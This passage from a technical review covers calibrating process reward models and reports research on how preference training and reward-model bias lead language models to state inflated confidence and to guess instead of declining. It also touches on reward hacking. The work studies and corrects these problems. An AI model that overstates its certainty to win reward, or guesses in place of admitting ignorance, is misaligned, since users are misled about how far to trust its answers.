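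They also applied the formula within a solution, using beam search, which keeps several promising prefixes, extends each with several possible next steps, and keeps the best results. Suppose the search keeps eight prefixes and the lowest of their cautious estimates is 0.1. The formula requires 44 attempts, so each prefix gets six extensions. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, this version answered 87.4% of problems correctly, compared with 82.8% for ordinary beam search, and used 37% as much computation. The team had the resources for only one run of each search, and pruned every five steps instead of at every step, so the gain in accuracy needs confirmation.

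### Learning every quantile at once

A PRM with a separate output for each quantile can contradict itself. It might put the 10% quantile at 0.40 and the 50% quantile at 0.35, but a probability can't be below 0.35 half the time and below 0.40 only a tenth of the time. The developer must also choose the quantiles before training. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems by learning one rising curve that gives the quantile at any level.

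One method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. When the cost is the squared distance and the values lie on a line, the optimal plan preserves their order. For example, moving 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in order costs 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17, whereas sending 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0 raises the total to 0.35. The optimal plan is therefore an increasing function, which can't produce crossed quantiles.

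Ma and colleagues guarantee this property with a neural network that is convex in one of its inputs, so its slope never falls as that input grows. The slope is the quantile curve. The network's other input is the PRM's internal state after a step, so each prefix gets its own curve. Training alternates between this network and a second convex network, adjusting each to the other.

A full curve also allows a better choice of N. Suppose the success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Putting the average, 0.5, into the formula gives seven attempts. But if the true probability is 0.1, seven attempts include a right answer only 52% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the whole curve and raise N until that average reaches C, which takes 38 attempts in this example.

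With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Ma and colleagues' method lowered the Brier score by an average of 66% on AIME, compared with 47% for quantile regression. On MATH500 the reductions were 44% and 25%, but those test data included the problems used for calibration. The comparison is also weak evidence about Park and colleagues' method, because the quantile regression here was a single linear layer on stored internal states, without fine-tuning of the PRM. Even before calibration, the Brier scores reported for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME differ, with Ma and colleagues reporting 0.716 and Park and colleagues 0.414.

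Calibration can also make a PRM's estimates worse. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, optimal transport raised the Brier score on AIME by an average of 52%, and quantile regression by 62%. For R1-Qwen-7B, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.47 under optimal transport. Ma and colleagues warn that their method can't recover useful estimates from a PRM with unreliable scores and that it is sensitive to a shift in the kind of problem. Math-Shepherd also needed less correction, since its uncalibrated Brier score on AIME was lower than the Qwen PRM's for all six policies. This fits the difference in training, as Math-Shepherd was trained on labels from rollouts and the Qwen PRM on labels of correctness.

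### Training on success counts

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train their PRM, BetaPRM, on the success counts themselves instead of the shares. For each prefix it predicts a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success probabilities between 0 and 1. The curve has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the curve is narrower. Its standard deviation is

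√( μ × (1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

For a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is √(0.16 / 5) = 0.18 at a concentration of 4 and √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04 at a concentration of 99. A true value of 0.6 or 0.95 is plausible under the first prediction but very unlikely under the second.

Training maximises the probability of the observed count. With α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ, the probability of K successes in N continuations is

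(N choose K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. Both predictions in the example imply an average of 12.8 successes in 16 continuations. The typical deviation from that average is 3.2 at the lower concentration and 1.7 at the higher one. If only eight continuations succeed, the result is 1.5 typical deviations away in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the narrow curve incurs a much larger loss. If 13 succeed, the narrow curve does better.

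Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to κ × |μ − K/N|, which discourages a high concentration κ when the mean μ is far from the observed share K/N. They apply the penalty only to κ, so that it doesn't fit the mean to noise in the share. Removing the penalty lowered average best-of-16 accuracy by one point. But even when a mean of 0.8 is correct, the share observed in 16 continuations typically differs from it by 0.1. The penalty therefore lowers κ everywhere, and developers shouldn't treat the resulting spread as a calibrated probability statement. The loss also doesn't force the spread to be wide on unfamiliar problems, a weakness that BetaPRM shares with reward models that predict a mean and a variance.

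Li and colleagues know of only one public training set with such counts, VisualPRM400K. Its problems include images, so they tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images and compared it with an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. To choose among 16 solutions, BetaPRM averages the means of each solution's steps and subtracts a penalty for the share of steps with a wide spread. Its average gain in accuracy over four benchmarks was between 1.3 and 3.4 points, depending on the language model it was built on. It was about as good as the ordinary PRM at finding wrong steps. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the team picked the penalty and the cut-off for "wide" from 15 combinations, while the ordinary PRM had no such settings.

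BetaPRM can also control sampling while it is under way:

1. The policy writes four solutions, and BetaPRM gives each a score and an average spread.
2. Sampling stops if the leader's score minus 0.3 times its spread is above every rival's score plus 0.3 times its spread.
3. Otherwise, the method takes the rival with the highest upper bound and cuts it at its first weak step, or at its most uncertain step if none is weak.
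4. The policy writes four new continuations from the cut, and the test repeats, up to 16 solutions.

A leader at 0.80 with a spread of 0.05 has a lower bound of 0.785. A rival at 0.75 with a spread of 0.10 has an upper bound of 0.78, so sampling stops. If the rival's spread were 0.20, its upper bound would be 0.81 and sampling would continue.

The method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2 points higher. Without the stopping test, accuracy was no better than with 16 independent solutions, and usually slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that extra solutions can mislead an imperfect PRM, much as a larger sample makes the top-scoring response more likely to be overrated. The same procedure did worse with an ordinary PRM and √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of the learned spread. Because this comparison changes both the PRM and the spread, it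 doesn't show how much κ itself contributes.

### Weighting an ensemble of scores

Qiao and colleagues' BayesianPRM addresses both parts of their error formula with 20 small heads on one language model. They add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head so that the heads don't become copies of one another. They train the heads on 80% of VisualPRM400K and use the rest to learn which heads to trust.

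A head gets weight on a held-out prefix if its score makes the observed number of successful continuations likely. For example, if four of 16 continuations succeed, a score of 0.3 makes that count about 170 million times as probable as a score of 0.9 does. New prefixes have no counts, so a second small network learns to predict the weights from the language model's internal state and the 20 scores.

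A second correction shifts weight towards low scores by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−score / 0.05) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If three heads score a step at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 0.81. After the correction, the third head has 97% of the weight and the final score is 0.61. The corrected weights are those of the imagined adversary in Hahami and colleagues' derivation of pessimism.

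Qiao and colleagues intend this correction to account for a change of policy, but it uses no information about the new policy. All the heads learn from the same labels. If they all output 0.9 because the labelling policy nearly always succeeds, the final score stays at 0.9 however weak the policy in use is. The correction can also only lower scores, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, so it increases the error when the PRM already underestimates a policy's success.

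On four benchmarks, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.173 for BayesianPRM, 0.209 for an ordinary PRM and 0.225 for BetaPRM. In best-of-16 selection, BayesianPRM was right 56.5% of the time, BetaPRM 55.7%, the ordinary PRM 55.0% and a majority vote 54.3%. BetaPRM therefore selected correct answers more often than the ordinary PRM despite being worse calibrated. A plain average of BayesianPRM's heads reached 55.4%, so weighting the heads added about one point. With another policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, BayesianPRM beat the ordinary PRM by 0.8 points.

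The labelling policy also affects calibration. Qiao and colleagues replaced the labels in the held-out 20% with counts from InternVL3-8B, the policy in use. BayesianPRM's average Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123, although its heads had still learned from the old labels. Their own version of Park and colleagues' method, fitted to the same new counts, reached 0.167, and temperature scaling reached 0.260. BayesianPRM's accuracy in best-of-16 selection rose only slightly, from 56.5% to 56.75%.

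### PRMs that write out their judgement

A generative PRM's confidence depends partly on which argument it happens to write. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for this case called chain-of-thought (CoT) Entropy. Park and colleagues describe the work as extending semantic entropy, which detects invented answers by their inconsistency.

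The PRM writes several judgements of the same step, and the method averages the probability of "correct" over them. With p for this average, the uncertainty in bits is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

An average of 0.95 gives 0.29 bits, and an average of 0.6 gives 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Ye and colleagues found that this measure identified unreliable verdicts in mathematics better than existing measures. A developer could ignore the most uncertain verdicts or have a person check them.

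CoT Entropy concerns the correctness of a step, not the success probability, and it doesn't calibrate anything by itself. If all the judgements repeat the same mistake, the entropy is close to zero. Because it depends only on the average judgement, it can also be the same for ten hesitant judgements as for ten confident ones that are evenly split. Repeated judgements also take a lot of compute. At 1,800 tokens per written check, the length reported for TIPS, checking a solution ten times takes 18,000 tokens.

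### Calibration while the policy is learning

Park, Ma, Li, Qiao and their respective colleagues all used their scores to choose, stop or extend solutions from policies that had already been trained, mostly in mathematics. None of the four groups trained a policy on the scores, so their results don't show whether calibrated step scores reduce reward hacking.

In reinforcement learning, the difference between the labelling policy and the policy in use changes with every update. If training raises a prefix's success probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the score from a PRM calibrated at the start is now 0.3 too low, and a correction that only lowers scores would widen the gap. Each repeat of Park and colleagues' procedure would take hundreds of thousands of continuations. Cui and colleagues used far less computation to keep their PRMs accurate by updating them on the policy's latest answers, but they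 did not measure the calibration of single steps.

How much calibration matters in training depends on the reward. An error that is the same for all solutions to a problem cancels when the algorithm subtracts their average reward. Setlur and colleagues' reward for progress is more sensitive to calibration errors because it depends on how much the score changes from one step to the next. A PRM can rank every prefix correctly and still get the size of that change wrong. For example, if a step raises the success probability from 0.2 to 0.5 but the PRM's scores go from 0.85 to 0.95, the step earns 0.1 instead of 0.3.

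## Does preference training make a model overconfident in its own answers, and can the reward correct it?

Preference training can make a model overconfident, partly because reward models tend to score a response higher just for expressing high confidence. Changing the reward removes much of this overconfidence, but the best results come from questions with a known answer, where a program can check whether the confidence was justified.

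### Two kinds of confidence

A reward model's uncertainty is about the score it gives, which is different from a policy's confidence that its answer is correct. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the policy replies that it is Sydney, with 95% confidence. That confidence is misplaced because the capital is Canberra. The reward model's uncertainty is about how much a judge would like the reply, and it could rightly be small if most judges don't know the answer and like a confident tone.

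Errors in the reward model can still harm the policy's calibration. Suppose the reward model adds half a point when a response ends in "Confidence: 9" instead of "Confidence: 2", whether or not the answer is right. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing the confident version rather than the other are about 150 times what they were before training. This bonus doesn't make the answers more accurate, but nearly all of them now state high confidence.

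Researchers also measure confidence by the probability that a policy assigns to the tokens of its answer. Training can distort this probability even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose the policy assigns 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and these are their true chances of being right. If the reward equals the chance of being right, A scores 0.2 more than B. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds on A from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², about 11, so the policy assigns A 92%. The policy is right to prefer A, but A's chance of being right is still 60%.

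### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was less well calibrated after the training that followed pretraining, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied confidence stated in words. It compared two open models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. Each model answered a set of common-sense questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions nearly always gave scores near the top.

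*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that preference-trained models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng and colleagues suspected the reward model and tested it on RewardBench. They added an instruction to state a confidence score, then appended a random score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They compared four cases:

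- the original pairs, without confidence scores
- the better response with a low score against the worse response with a high one
- the better response with a high score against the same response with a low one
- the worse response with a high score against the same response with a low one.

On the original pairs, the reward models usually preferred the better response. They chose the worse response much more often when it had the high score. Between two copies of the same response, they consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even if the response was bad. A DPO-trained model, whose implied reward can also rank responses, had the same bias.

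Part of the cause may be that people favour answers that sound confident. The reward models were also extrapolating beyond their training data, because preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores. An uncertainty estimate might flag their rewards as unreliable, unless it came from an ensemble whose members all shared the bias towards confidence.

### Correcting the reward model's bias

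Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model with the loss

−log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) ),

where "high" and "low" are the appended confidence scores. This rewards high confidence on responses that annotators preferred and low confidence on those they rejected. It needs no answer key, but a rejected response isn't always wrong. If both responses are correct and one is merely better written, the loss still teaches the reward model to favour low confidence on the other.

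The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to between 0 and 1, from the response and scores what remains. With r for that score and m for a running average of recent scores, the new reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

Stating high confidence raises the reward only for responses that score above the average, m. If m is 1 and a response scores 2, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.8, and stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. For a response that scores 0, stating 0.9 lowers the reward to −0.8, and stating 0.1 raises it to 0.8.

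However, the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s. A policy therefore maximizes its reward by claiming complete certainty when it expects an above-average score and none when it expects a below-average one, and it has no incentive to state an intermediate value such as 0.6. The running average also pools scores from different prompts, although a Bradley–Terry reward model gives those scores no common zero point.

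The team trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it reasoned first. The column "PPO with confidence prompts" shows the results of training with an uncorrected reward model when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score.

| Questions | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-C |
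|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.155 |
| Object counting | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.253 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.554 | 0.329 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.550 | 0.380 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO harms calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of the twelve combinations of question set and prompting style. For Mistral-7B without written reasoning, it raised the ECE on five of the six question sets, by less than 0.02 each time.

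Llama3-8B's ECE fell because its accuracy rose, not because it became less confident. On GSM8K, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. For Llama3-8B, this was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after.

Asking the model to state its confidence during training tests this more directly, because the biased reward model then scores the stated confidence. Training this way raised Llama3-8B's ECE above its level before PPO in nine of the twelve combinations. The corrected rewards lowered it again, and both corrected methods did about as well as ordinary PPO on two tests of general helpfulness. A DPO version of the first correction also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

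Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness. After PPO-M, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.011 on science questions answered without written reasoning, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its average confidence matched its accuracy of 89%, but a user couldn't have used the scores to tell which answers to doubt.

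### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues start from a different problem. Many developers now train reasoning models with an answer check alone. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than an error. Their method, RLCR, has the policy state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and uses the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

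where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer.

Suppose a policy's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the policy gives a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it gives a confidence of 1.0, its reward is 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20.

| Stated confidence | Correctness reward | RLCR reward |
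|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns an average of

p² − (q − p)².

The second part is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so the policy gets the most reward by reporting its confidence accurately. The first part grows with p, so the policy also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

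Without the correctness term, the reward would be only the negative Brier score, and the policy could earn the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The choice of scoring rule matters too. If the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome replaced the negative Brier score, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The penalty in RLCR never exceeds 1, so a deliberate error has no advantage.

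The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
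|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE added up to 100% on HotpotQA and AUROC was 0.50, as they would be for a model that claims certainty on every question. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Its AUROC was 0.69, so its confidence scores also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The separate confidence model nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, but it has to be as large as the policy and run alongside it.

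When the same team trained models on mathematics problems, RLCR gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same. The separate confidence model also had an ECE of 0.10.

RLCR prompts the policy to analyze its uncertainty before it states a numerical confidence. This analysis improves calibration, but the reward matters more. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, while the model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.34 even when it wrote the same kind of analysis. The analysis also made responses about twice as long.

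Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Their model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidence in the possible answers to a question added up to more than 1.

These results don't show that the method would work in preference training, because they compare it with a correctness reward. For an essay or advice, a learned judge would have to decide what counts as correct, and the policy would learn to state the chance that the judge approves. Suppose 60% of the policy's answers are right, and a lenient judge accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 80% of the answers, so the policy would earn the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.8.

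### Supervising confidence during reasoning

RLCR judges confidence only once, after the answer. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, also supervise it along the way. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the method cuts the text at several points.
2. At each cut, the policy has to stop reasoning and answer at once, several times over. The share of correct answers shows how close the reasoning is to a solution.
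3. A small network, called a probe, reads the policy's internal state at the cut and predicts this share. Its prediction is the confidence.
4. The method sorts the cuts into good ones, where at least half of the answers are correct, and bad ones.
5. The policy's reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus 0.1 times the average confidence at the good cuts minus the average confidence at the bad cuts.

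Suppose four cuts give shares of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average confidence is 0.75 at the good cuts and 0.55 at the bad ones, so the margin is 0.20 and adds 0.02 to the reward. If all the cuts are good, the margin is the average confidence, and if all are bad, it is the negative of that average.

The shares differ from the success probabilities that PRMs often predict, because the policy can't continue its reasoning. Halfway through a sound calculation, the share may be low even though the policy would soon reach the answer if it could continue.

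The margin alone doesn't calibrate confidence, since confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 give the same margin as 0.3 and 0.1. Confidence matches actual success because the probe is trained on the recorded shares throughout. The margin reward changes the policy to favour reasoning whose internal states let the probe separate good cuts from bad ones.

To find out which part of the design matters, the team trained four versions that all used the probe. They differed in whether the reward depended on confidence at the end or at the cuts, and in whether it used the Brier score or a margin. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the ECE on three sets of competition problems.

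| Confidence reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Margin, at the end | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Brier score, at the cuts | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin, at the cuts (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Applying the Brier score at the cuts instead of at the end reduced the ECE by 46% to 71%, while accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. This is direct evidence that supervising the process improves calibration. The margin's further advantage is less certain because each AIME test has only 30 problems.

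Across five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for training on correctness alone. The starting model had an ECE of 0.101, so RLCM mainly prevented a loss of calibration. RLCM wasn't the best method on every benchmark. On AMC problems, for example, its ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.045 for correctness training.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the rise in error from 0.101 to 0.130 under correctness training either. Wang and colleagues calculated the part of the error that comes from overconfidence, and its average barely changed (0.066 before training, 0.065 after). Overconfidence increased on the hard AIME problems, but on the easier MATH problems the probe was underconfident, and training made it more so.

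RLCR did much worse here than in its own paper, with an average ECE of 0.189, and 0.562 on graduate-level science questions. It used confidence stated in words, whereas RLCM and the correctness-trained model used the probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But it shows that RLCR's good results don't necessarily carry over to another model and training set.

Better confidence estimates also made voting more accurate. With several answers sampled per problem, weighting each vote by its confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% for the correctness-trained model, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% for RLCR. RLCM's confidence estimates also let the policy stop reasoning earlier at a given target accuracy.

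Stated confidence is less dependable in agents, which work over many turns. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in an attempt.

### How often current models guess

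The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer questions that they should decline. Its AA-Omniscience test covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. What it calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain Astra's rate.

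Some other models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a guessing rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The small model LFM3-1.7B also had one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration. A model that answered every question and attached an accurate probability to each answer would have a rate of 100%. The rate depends on when a model declines to answer, which is influenced by how tests are scored. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, argues that most benchmarks reward such guessing and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero, so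 guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

None of these figures isolates preference training as the cause. The models differ in their pretraining data, in how much of their later training used answer checks, and in how their developers taught them to decline. To measure the effect of preference training, a developer would have to test the same model on the same questions before and after that training.
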